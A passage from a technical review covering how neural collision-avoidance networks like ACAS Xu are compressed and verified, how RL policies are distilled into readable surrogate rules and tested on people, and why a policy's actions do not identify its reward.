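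The maps also assume exact knowledge of the intruder's position. In operation, ACAS Xu estimates several possible states, weights each one, and picks the advisory with the highest weighted average score. Near a border on the map, the system may therefore give a different advisory from the one the map shows at the most likely position. This is one reason the designers needed a network that reproduces the scores and not just the best advisory.

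Drawing a flight on one of these maps is harder than with the toy controller. When the aircraft turns by 3 degrees, the intruder's relative heading also changes by 3 degrees, and the previous advisory may change, so the flight moves to a different map every second. An animation can show this by redrawing the map at each step and marking the intruder's position on it. A single map with the whole flight drawn over it would show advisories that the system never gave.

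### Matching maps, different flights

Julian and colleagues first trained one large network, whose advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points. It was 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation. They tested these in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise.

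The table penalizes "clear of conflict" if the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The first version of the small networks had trouble with this penalty because it starts abruptly, by as much as 15 points, and a small network can't easily reproduce such a jump. Taking the penalty out of the training data and subtracting it again after the network had run improved the fit, and the maps of the network and the table then matched well. But the probability of a reversal, in which an advisory switches from one direction to the other, was still 0.0435 for the network, compared with 0.0270 for the table.

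The explanation lay in a step that the maps left out. Before ACAS Xu picks an advisory, it subtracts further costs from some of the scores. One of these costs lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" and weak turns after a strong turn, so that strong turns don't end too early. Whether such a cost changes the advisory depends on the gap between the best score and the next. An invented example shows the problem:

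| | Weak right | Strong right | Best before the cost | Weak right after a cost of 1 | Best after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −1.0 | −1.5 | weak right | −2.0 | strong right |
| Network | −0.8 | −2.2 | weak right | −1.8 | weak right |

The network's gaps were too wide because the researchers had penalised errors more heavily in training when they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. This helped the network keep the advisories in the right order, but it also pushed the best score up and the others down. The run-time costs then failed to change the advisory where they should have.

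For the repair, Julian and colleagues added the costs to the table first, worked out which advisory was best, and used that advisory in the training penalty. The results for all the versions are as follows:

| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Probability of a reversal | Probability of a split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 |
| First small networks | 1.846 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 |
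| With the abrupt penalty taken out | 1.564 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 |
| Trained with run-time costs | 1.451 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 |

The repair removed almost three quarters of the excess reversals, which is good evidence that the costs were the main cause. Split advisories, in which "clear of conflict" interrupts a series of turns, fit this explanation less well. Julian and colleagues expected that ending strong turns too early would also produce more of them, but the networks had fewer than the table, and the repair made them slightly more common. The final network's lower rate of near collisions is only weak evidence of an improvement. The difference is about 21 near collisions in 10 million encounters, if all encounters carry equal weight, and that could easily be chance.

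Plotting the advisories after adding the costs would have revealed the problem. When the researchers did this, the region of strong turns had grown in the table's map but much less in the network's.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Simulations can only sample encounters. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead tried to prove that an early set of 45 networks always prevents near collisions. A near collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally when they are no longer vertically separated. Bak and Tran made the conditions as easy as possible by assuming that both aircraft fly at constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the other aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once.

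The proof starts from the near collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into small sets. In the first attempt there were 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the network on those earlier states, and keep the ones where it gives the advisory that leads to the near collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't active yet.

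Step 3 would never end with continuous inputs, so Bak and Tran rounded the inputs before they entered the network. They first rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. If the search reaches 60,760 feet, some flight with rounded inputs ends in a near collision. Bak and Tran then replay that flight without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, the researchers round more finely and search again.

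The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed in the replay. The table lists four of the failures, with speeds in feet per second.

| Own speed | Intruder's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but too slowly |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft turned back into the intruder's path |
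| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft kept turning right in the final seconds |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right 16 seconds before the end |

The flight in the second row is the most worrying. The two aircraft came within 254 feet of each other with the networks' advisories, but would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight.

The flight in the last row, which comes from a separate search for slow intruders, has a probable cause that is easy to miss on a map. The network receives the angle to the intruder as a number between −π and π, or −180 and 180 degrees, and the two ends of this range meet directly behind the aircraft. In one second, the angle went from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees. The intruder's direction changed by only 1.3 degrees, but the network's input jumped by almost 359. The advisory switched at the same moment. Bak and Tran call the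 jump a strong candidate for the cause, although they didn't retrain the network without it to check. On a map seen from above, the jump lies along a line running straight back from the aircraft. A border between left and right turns looks natural there, so a reader has little reason to suspect the input format.

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation finds such cases. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude throughout, and another 100 batches in which the aircraft lost vertical separation during the flight. On average, a same-altitude batch contained 17.07 near collisions and a batch of the second kind contained 0.07. At the lower rate, about 93% of batches contain no near collisions, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 64 million runs. The intruder flew faster than 927 feet per second in every same-altitude failure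 that the simulations found, but the backward search found one with the intruder at 390 feet per second.

These rates don't measure how often the networks would fail in real traffic, because the simulations drew every speed in the permitted range with equal probability. An aircraft flying at 114 feet per second with an intruder right behind it at 1,100 is an unusual encounter. The result also concerns an early prototype. But even a single failure disproves the claim that the networks are safe throughout their intended range.

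The proof succeeded for a narrower range of the aircraft's own speed, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. In that range, the system with rounded inputs had no near collision for any intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It doesn't extend to the original networks without rounding. It also checks the distance only once a second, and at a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second two aircraft can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second.

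### Proofs about a region and proofs about a flight

Much of the research on these networks proves something more limited. A verification program takes a region of inputs, such as all distances between two values and all angles between two others, and a condition on the output. It either proves that the condition holds everywhere in the region or returns an input that violates it. A proof covers the inputs between grid points, which a plot leaves unchecked however fine its grid. The method works because these networks consist of linear pieces. Within each piece the scores are simple formulas, and the program can rule out many pieces at a time.

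*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses ten such conditions for ACAS Xu. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 tests. One condition requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

A policy that alternates between advising strong left and strong right turns always meets this condition, because it always advises a turn. But the turns cancel out, and the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder. Meeting the condition at each moment doesn't guarantee safety, which depends on the whole sequence of advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) therefore describe such conditions as sanity checks in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

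Proofs about regions can still correct what someone concludes from a map. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, grouped the known inputs of one ACAS Xu network into clusters with the same correct advisory and tested the 40 densest. They proved that the network gives the right advisory everywhere in 18 of these clusters and found wrong advisories in six. For most of the rest, the program ran out of time. They also examined two-dimensional slices of the six faulty clusters, varying only the intruder's distance and angle. The slices of two clusters contained no wrong advisory, so someone who looked only at those slices would have missed the faults. Experts on the system confirmed the errors in the other four but considered them minor cases close to a border.

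Proving something about a flight requires combining the network with a model of how the aircraft move, as *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) also points out. Julian and Kochenderfer did this by working forwards in time. They divided the inputs into small cells and used verification programs to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. They then used the aircraft model to find every cell the flight could reach one second later. If no chain of cells leads to a near collision, the system is safe as long as the aircraft stay within the limits of the model. The method can also include pilot delay and sensor errors.

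They proved safety for two simplified open-source systems, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. HorizontalCAS fixes the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. That excludes the pairing of a very slow aircraft with a very fast intruder that appears in two of the failures above, so the two results don't contradict each other. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at the same values, they could prove that their own networks were safe with rounded inputs.

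The forward method counts a whole cell as reachable at each step even if the aircraft can reach only part of it, so it may report a near collision that can't happen. The backward search avoids this by replaying each failure on the original system.

Vertical systems can fail too. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) examines networks of this kind over flights of any length. It proves that the two networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe. It also finds a case in which the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network reversed it to a descent at the same rate. A near collision followed six seconds later. A map for that previous advisory would show only a patch of "descend", with nothing to mark it as a mistake.

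### Exact copies of the table

Two works from 2026 instead make the compressed system agree exactly with the table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, first measured how far five of the widely used networks differ from the tables. The networks agreed at 92% to 99% of the points where a table has "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of the points where it has a turn. An average over all points obscures the lower agreement on turns, because "clear of conflict" fills most of the table. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different versions, however. These tables have about 450 million points in total, nearly four times as many as the one Julian and colleagues compressed.

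Boniol and colleagues replaced the networks with decision diagrams, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that share their common parts. Using one diagram for each previous advisory, they shrank a 944-megabyte table to less than 3 megabytes without changing a single advisory. This exact form let them test the ten conditions on the tables themselves, and four failed for at least one previous advisory. Some of these failures don't contradict earlier proofs, because researchers had checked six of the conditions on only one network each. But a failure could mean that either the table or the condition is wrong, and we can't tell which by copying the table more faithfully.

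Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, kept the networks and added a small lookup table to correct their mistakes. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. The system checks the stored points first and uses the network only if it finds no match. For HorizontalCAS, the networks alone were right at 99.65% of the points, and the whole system, including the table, takes up 4.76 mebibytes (about 5 megabytes). For VerticalCAS, the figures are 97.77% and 223 mebibytes.

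The agreement is complete at the grid points. Between them, the system rounds the input to the nearest grid point, while some versions of ACAS X blend the scores of neighbouring points. An earlier type of safety net instead used formal proofs to cover whole boxes of inputs. Christensen and colleagues also found the horizontal networks harder to train. They suspect the jump between −180 and 180 degrees, which probably also caused the network to err in Bak and Tran's search. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly all the way round, but haven't tested this yet. Their systems are also much smaller than the real ones. Covering the full range of speeds and distances would take about 1.2 billion points for each horizontal network instead of 53,792.

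Both methods discard the advisories' scores, which mattered in 2018. The decision diagrams store only the best advisory, and Christensen and colleagues trained their final networks to reproduce only the best advisory. Without scores to subtract run-time costs from, designers have to build those costs into the table before they compress it. Boniol and colleagues point out that ACAS Xu also needs the scores to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

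An exact copy also has the table's failures. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, the table itself had about 1.5 near collisions per 10,000 encounters. But rounding makes a proof about whole flights easier. A system that always rounds its inputs to a grid has a finite number of them, so a backward search like Bak and Tran's could examine the system that actually flies rather than an approximation of it.

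## Summarising the surface as a rule, and testing whether people can use it

The decision diagrams for ACAS Xu reproduce every advisory in the table, but at almost 3 megabytes they are far too long for anyone to read. Most attempts to summarise a policy instead replace it with a surrogate, a rule that is simple enough for a person to follow but sometimes gives a different action from the policy. The curves and heat maps fitted to the wind-farm network were such a surrogate.

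### Fitting the rule and checking it

A surrogate can take several forms. A linear formula multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the speed above 2?", and ends in an action. One can write either of them out as a short program. For a symbolic expression, a search program tries combinations of the inputs and operations such as multiplication and square roots, and keeps short ones that fit well. The procedure is much the same in each case:

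1. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the policy's action there.
3. Fit the surrogate to these pairs of states and actions.
4. Compare the surrogate's actions with the policy's on states that weren't used for fitting.
5. Let the surrogate control the environment, and record its return, the total reward it earns in a run.

Step 4 measures fidelity. With discrete actions, this is the share of states in a set S on which the surrogate π̂ and the policy π agree:

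F = (1/|S|) Σ 1{π̂(s) = π(s)}

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so for them we use the average error or R² instead.

A small example shows why step 5 is necessary. An agent moves along a corridor of 20 squares. On each square it can walk or jump, and either action takes it to the next square. The exception is square 15, which is followed by a pit that only a jump clears. The agent loses 1 point for each walk and 2 for each jump, and earns 100 for reaching the end. The policy jumps on square 15 and walks everywhere else. Surrogate A always walks. Surrogate B jumps on square 15 and on five other squares where it doesn't need to.

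| Rule | Fidelity | Return | Weighted fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 100% | 79 | 100% |
| Surrogate A | 95% | −15 | 17% |
| Surrogate B | 75% | 74 | 96% |

Surrogate A disagrees with the policy on one square and falls into the pit every time, while Surrogate B disagrees on five squares and loses only 5 points.

The last column weights each square by the policy's expected return from that square minus the return after taking the worst action once. On square 15 the policy can still earn 93 points and walking earns −1, so the weight is 94. On every other square it is 1. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, describe a fitting method called Q-DAgger that uses these weights to prioritise matching the policy where a mistake would lose the most points. If the policy's estimated scores are inaccurate,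 the weights will be too.

Mistakes also add up over time. If a surrogate agrees with the policy on 98% of states, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of 100 steps without a disagreement is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A single disagreement can lead to a state that the policy never visits, for which the surrogate had no training examples. A method called DAgger addresses this by running the surrogate instead of the policy after the first round, labelling the states it reaches with the actions the policy would have taken, and refitting the surrogate to all the data so far. In experiments by Kohler and colleagues, DAgger did better than fitting once to the policy's own runs, on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

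### SILVER and ReShap

To pick the states for fitting, SILVER, a method by Li, Siddique and Cao, first uses Shapley values from game theory to calculate how much each input contributes to the policy's output in a given state. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that input becomes known, over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. The expected output is an average over the inputs that are still unknown. For the policy π = x₁·x₃, with two independent inputs that average zero, the expected output stays at 0 when only one input is known. At x₁ = x₃ = 1, it rises to 1 when the second input becomes known. Each input comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets a value of ½.

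SILVER then sorts the states by their Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions, and looks for states on the border between two clusters. The surrogate is a formula fitted to these border states. This works for two actions, but with more actions a border state may lie near several clusters, so it is unclear which action belongs to it. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) solved this by labelling each border state with the action the policy takes there.

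They tested the method on two Atari games, after a network had compressed the screen images to 16 features. The method uses one border state for each pair of actions, which gives 36 states for MsPacman's 9 actions and 153 for RoadRunner's 18. Sets this small can hardly represent a whole game, and the results were erratic. A logistic regression (a formula that gives each action a probability) matched one MsPacman policy on 82.9% of states but played badly. A decision tree for RoadRunner matched its policy on only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the policy.

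In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the border states and fitted the surrogates to every state the policy visited in its recorded runs. They added LunarLander, in which a spacecraft with three engines has to land between two flags. They trained policies with three learning algorithms, PPO, DQN and A2C. The table gives the surrogates' returns as a percentage of the original policy's.

| Task and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
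|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

The table omits A2C for the two Atari games because those policies always took the same action, so a surrogate can match them perfectly just by choosing that action. A rule that always chooses one action also has high fidelity when the policy takes that action very often, so fidelity is worth reporting separately for each action.

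Linear regression failed because it treats the numbers that label the actions as quantities. In LunarLander, 0 means doing nothing, 1 the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. A prediction midway between doing nothing and firing the main engine is therefore close to 1, which fires the left engine. A region map with blended colours has the same fault.

In the bottom row, the tree agreed with the policy on 78.0% of states and logistic regression on 73.0%, but logistic regression earned more than four times as much. Qian and colleagues therefore treat the return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense if the goal is a readable controller to replace the network. But a surrogate that earns nearly twice as much as the network must be doing something the network doesn't do, which is a warning sign for anyone trying to understand the network. The surrogate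 also hides the fact that the original policy was evidently poor.

Another problem with the trees is that the published drawings stop after three questions for readability, while the fidelity and returns come from the full trees. Readers therefore see a simpler rule than the one that was evaluated.

How much a reader learns from the rule also depends on its inputs. One path in the LunarLander tree fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and isn't turning much to one side, which is easy to understand. A path in a MsPacman tree leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. This is just as easy to follow, but nobody knows what these features stand for in the game.

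### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that could replace them. They started from Zachary Lipton's idea of simulatability, a person's ability to predict a model's output from its input. Lipton distinguishes how hard it is to work out the output for a single input from how hard it is to read through the whole model. A large tree may be easy to follow for a single input but hard to read in full, because each input takes only one path through it.

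The researchers fitted about 40,000 surrogates to trained networks: linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and very small neural networks. They converted the surrogates to plain Python programs without loops or built-in matrix operations, since a person would also have to calculate one step at a time. They used the time to run the program once as a proxy for the first sense of simulatability, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the second.

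No type of surrogate was best in every environment. A small neural network offered the best compromise between readability and return on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. None of the fitted surrogates could solve Seaquest, which has 180 inputs.

To validate the two measurements, Kohler and colleagues point out that the results agree with earlier studies of people. Trees are more readable than networks when measured by running time, as in those studies, while a network can be more readable than a tree when measured by size, as Lipton had argued. But two measurements that can rank the same policies in opposite orders will fit a wide range of findings. Neither measurement accounts for whether the inputs mean anything to the reader.

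One of their programs also shows that a short rule can be hard to interpret. It is for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The inputs are the position x and the speed v, and the program picks the action with the highest score:

left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

no push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The action for any x and v can be calculated from these nine numbers, but few people could tell from them how the car behaves. Setting the scores for left and right equal gives the border between pushing left and pushing right, v = 0.0443x + 0.0133. Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, the border is at v = −0.009. The car pushes right there unless it is rolling left faster than 0.009, so it mostly pushes in the direction it is moving, which builds up the swing. A region map would show this border at a glance, along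 with a third region where the car is moving right quickly and doesn't push.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee a natural description either. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) fitted a tree to an expert's schedule for fertilising maize, with three amounts of fertiliser applied 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The tree reproduced the schedule perfectly, but by testing conditions such as whether the nitrogen value minus the days since planting is below −39.5. Someone who saw only the tree would have trouble recovering the schedule.

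### Asking people to rate a policy or follow it

In the same work, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods, including the researchers' own, which produces tree programs. Participants rated how well they could see which inputs matter, how the policy uses them, and whether it picks the right action for the right reasons. The tree programs got the highest ratings on all three. These ratings show which policies looked understandable, but the study didn't test whether participants understood them, since they didn't have to predict an action or find a fault.

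The researchers also edited their programs, which is a more demanding test. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the tree program rarely brought any to the surface. After the researchers added one line that sends the submarine up once it has a diver on board, the program rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. However, the researchers knew both the method and the game, so this result doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same.

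Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a decision tree for MsPacman and four sets of feature values, and asked them to predict which action the tree would choose. They also recorded how long people took and how much they trusted the tree. Qian and Zhao had used the same design with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Neither study compared trees with another format, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that trees are easier to use than, say, region maps.

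The questions in the larger study also seem to belong to the older tree. The second question gives values of about 6,188 for feature 2, 765 for feature 4 and 6,893 for feature 12. With these values, three comparisons in the older tree lead to action 7. The new tree's worked example uses features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds no higher than about 20. The participants' answers are therefore poor evidence about the new tree. The task also tests only the first sense of simulatability, because a person can compare three numbers with three thresholds without learning anything about how the policy plays.

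### Asking people to find weak spots

*Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* (Groß, Klauck and colleagues, 2022) tested something closer to how an engineer would use a policy plot. In Racetrack, a car on a grid has to reach the goal without hitting a wall. It has nine actions: accelerate by one unit in any of eight directions, or keep its current velocity. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, so a map of the track at one velocity is a slice of the state space.

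The researchers placed a small symbol, or glyph, on each square. The simplest glyph is a coloured drop that points in the direction of the chosen action. A second shows the sum of all nine directions, weighted by their scores, so it loses information in the same way as the arrows for the maze-solving mouse. The most detailed glyph shows all nine scores, with eight spikes around a central ring.

The study had 20 participants, all familiar with policies and neural network training. They had to judge how good a policy was and find regions where it was weak or undecided, and 84% of their multiple-choice answers were correct. They also compared versions of a policy from different stages of training to find places where further training had made it worse. They identified 80% of these correctly from a list of candidates, and 95% of their answers were right when they searched for them themselves.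 Reading glyphs stacked on top of each other was harder. Of the participants, 55% preferred the simplest glyph.

These are good results, and they come from questions about the policy's quality rather than its output at one point. The main weakness is that the study had no control group, so we can't tell how many of the weak regions the participants would have found with a plain region map, or just by watching the car drive.

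*Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, studied a version of Racetrack with traffic and included a control group. Half of the 68 students could use a tool that marked situations close to a crash and showed speeds, actions and random disturbances. The other half saw only the recorded paths. In the first part, the students classified situations, for example as an avoidable accident or one caused by a random skid. The group with the tool was right more often on most questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

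In the second part, the students had 30 minutes to find and explain an example of each kind of situation. The group with the tool gave about 15% more correct answers and properly explained 90% of them, a 22% improvement over the control group. Both differences were significant at the 1% level. The tool helped people search, but it had already marked the critical situations for them. It also displays recorded runs rather than the policy's surface, so the study is stronger evidence for better tools in general than for any particular way of drawing a policy.

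### Asking people whether a rule is safe

The most discouraging results come from *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), a study of formal specifications. These are precise logical statements about what a system must do and when, such as "reach the flag within 20 steps and never enter this area". Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described such specifications as interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

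In their own experiment, 62 adults looked at a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each paired with a specification, and decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer that every such plan would win, that no plan could satisfy the specification, or that some plans would satisfy it and still lose. The specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

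On average, people were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the full set were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have been right about half the time. People leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety check, wrongly accepting a specification is a worse error than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets dangerous rules through.

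The three formats made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu told MIT News that formal methods may make systems interpretable in a restricted sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation".

This result doesn't carry over directly to policy surfaces or surrogates, because a specification allows many plans, while a deterministic policy gives one action in each state. But judging whether a policy is safe is a similar task, since a person has to think through all the runs that could follow from different starting points.

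### Do training, tools and narrower questions help?

The participants may simply have lacked practice. People who knew formal methods scored higher in the capture-the-flag experiment, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and the 13 most experienced participants were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that these experts mostly write specifications and rarely check them by hand, so training in auditing might work better. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's checking with active learning, a standard teaching method. The paper's full title begins "Still Tricky Logic" and ends "Even When Showing Your Work", which suggests that the training didn't make the task easy.

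There is better evidence that people can answer narrower questions. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged whether one given sequence of events satisfied a formula, rather than whether every possible plan would win. Those participants were right more often, though they also had training in logic and only two answers to choose from. Even they found it harder to recognise sequences that violated the formula than sequences that satisfied it. The question must also match what the person needs to know. Someone may correctly read off the toy controller's force at every point and still not realise that a delay of 1.1 seconds makes the mass swing forever.

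Siu and colleagues suggest showing several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that people can't approve the only one they are shown. They also suggest showing example runs next to the rule. Both ideas would be easy to apply to a policy surface, for instance by drawing trajectories on two heat maps and asking which controller overshoots more.

None of these studies gave one group a map of a policy and another group a tree or formula for the same policy. The MountainCar program would suit such an experiment because it has only two inputs. Participants could predict the action at points they hadn't seen, then say which starting points let the car get out of the valley. A simulation would supply the correct answers. Some of the policies should be faulty, because if all of them were good, people could score well by approving everything.

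## Why the surface does not reveal the goal

Inferring a policy's purpose means working backwards from its actions to a reward that they would maximise. Many rewards lead to the same actions, so knowing the policy exactly at every input is not enough to determine its purpose. This applies even to the toy controller, whose purpose seems easy to read from the surface because it pushes its mass towards the target and brakes it on the way in.

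*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces this inverse problem to a 1964 paper by Kalman on control systems. Ng and Russell (2000) brought it to reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One difficulty is that a reward of zero at every step makes every policy optimal, because every policy then earns a total of zero. Any other constant reward has the same effect if all runs are the same length.

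Ng and Russell also worked out which other rewards fit a given policy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates their result that a policy is optimal if the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Comparing each such deviation with the policy gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Together the inequalities define the region of rewards that fit, which always includes the reward that is zero everywhere.

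Some of the rewards in this region differ only by a positive multiplier or an added constant, which doesn't change what the agent should do in any environment. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents. Other rewards in the region seem to express quite different aims.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described a large family of such rewards in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where a run ends, and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a as follows:

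R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs:

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total reward from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* also explain that shaping shifts the scores of all actions in a state equally, so their order doesn't change.

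A shaped reward can look misleading, as an example with three squares in a row shows. The agent can step left, step right or stay, and the run ends with a reward of 1 when the agent reaches square 3. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(1) = 5 and Φ(2) = Φ(3) = 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 |

Under the shaped reward, the agent should still go to square 3, even though that reward seems to describe an agent whose goal is to be on square 1. From square 1, staying forever earns −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, while walking to square 3 earns −5 + 0.9 × 1 = −4.1.

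Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other added term preserves the best policy in every possible environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this remains true for a much smaller set of environments. But in a single known environment, many other changes to the reward leave the best policy unchanged.

### Four costs for one controller

For the toy controller we can calculate some of these rewards directly. Leave out the limit on the force, and call the force u. Control engineers usually minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed:

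total cost = ∫ (q₁x² + q₂v² + ru²) dt

The weights q₁, q₂ and r set the price of distance, speed and force. For a mass of one unit without friction, the best controller is u = −k₁x − k₂v, with

k₁ = √(q₁/r),  k₂ = √(q₂/r + 2√(q₁/r))

The toy controller has k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 1. Solving for the weights gives q₁/r = 0.25 and q₂/r = 0, so the controller minimises the total of 0.25x² + u² over time. This total doesn't include speed, although a unit of speed changes the force twice as much as a unit of distance. The controller brakes because overshooting the target would add more to the total later, but someone looking at the surface could easily conclude that the designer wanted to keep the speed down.

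One can check this result by rewriting the cost:

0.25x² + u² = (u + 0.5x + v)² − d/dt(0.5x² + xv + v²)

For any motion that comes to rest at the target, the last term adds up to a number that depends only on the starting position and speed. The controller can therefore influence only the squared term, and u = −0.5x − v makes that term zero.

Adding the term v·u to the cost does not change the best controller. The force u is the rate of change of the speed v, so v·u is the rate of change of v²/2. Over any motion that comes to rest, it adds up to −v(0)²/2, whatever the controller does in between. Yet the new cost seems to reward braking for its own sake, because v·u is negative whenever the force opposes the motion. Adding v² + xu also leaves the best controller unchanged, because it is the rate of change of xv. The last column of the table gives the lowest possible total cost for a start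 at x = 2 and v = 1.

| Cost | What it seems to ask for | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25x² + u² | reach the target with little force | 5 |
| 0.25x² + u² + vu | the same, with a bonus for braking | 4.5 |
| 0.25x² + v² + xu + u² | the same, with a penalty for speed | 3 |
| (u + 0.5x + v)² | follow the formula | 0 |

The toy controller achieves the lowest total in every row. The last cost only penalises any force that differs from the controller's own. It doesn't make reaching the target a goal, and one can build a cost like this for any policy.

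### How much the actions determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what remains open when the data are perfect and the environment is known. The answer depends on what one can observe:

| Known exactly | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | any change that keeps the same actions best |
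| The probabilities of an agent that errs at random in a known way | potential shaping and redistribution |
| The scores of the best policy | redistribution |

"Redistribution" applies when an action can lead to several next states. It raises the reward for reaching one of them and lowers it for another, keeping the average the same.

A region map belongs in the first row, where the ambiguity is greatest. One can assign any value to each state and then choose rewards that give the best action exactly that value and every other action a value lower by any chosen amount.

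An agent's random errors narrow down its possible goals because they show how close a decision was. In the usual model, called Boltzmann-rational, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's score and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. If β is 1 and the agent goes left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27, the score for left is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

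The score surfaces reveal even more, because they can distinguish rewards that share a region map. On the three squares, the score for moving from 1 to 2 is 0.9 with the original reward and −4.1 with the shaped one. Subtracting 0.9 times the best score on square 2, which is 1 in both cases, gives 0 and −5, the two rewards in the table. Any errors in a trained network's scores carry over to the inferred reward.

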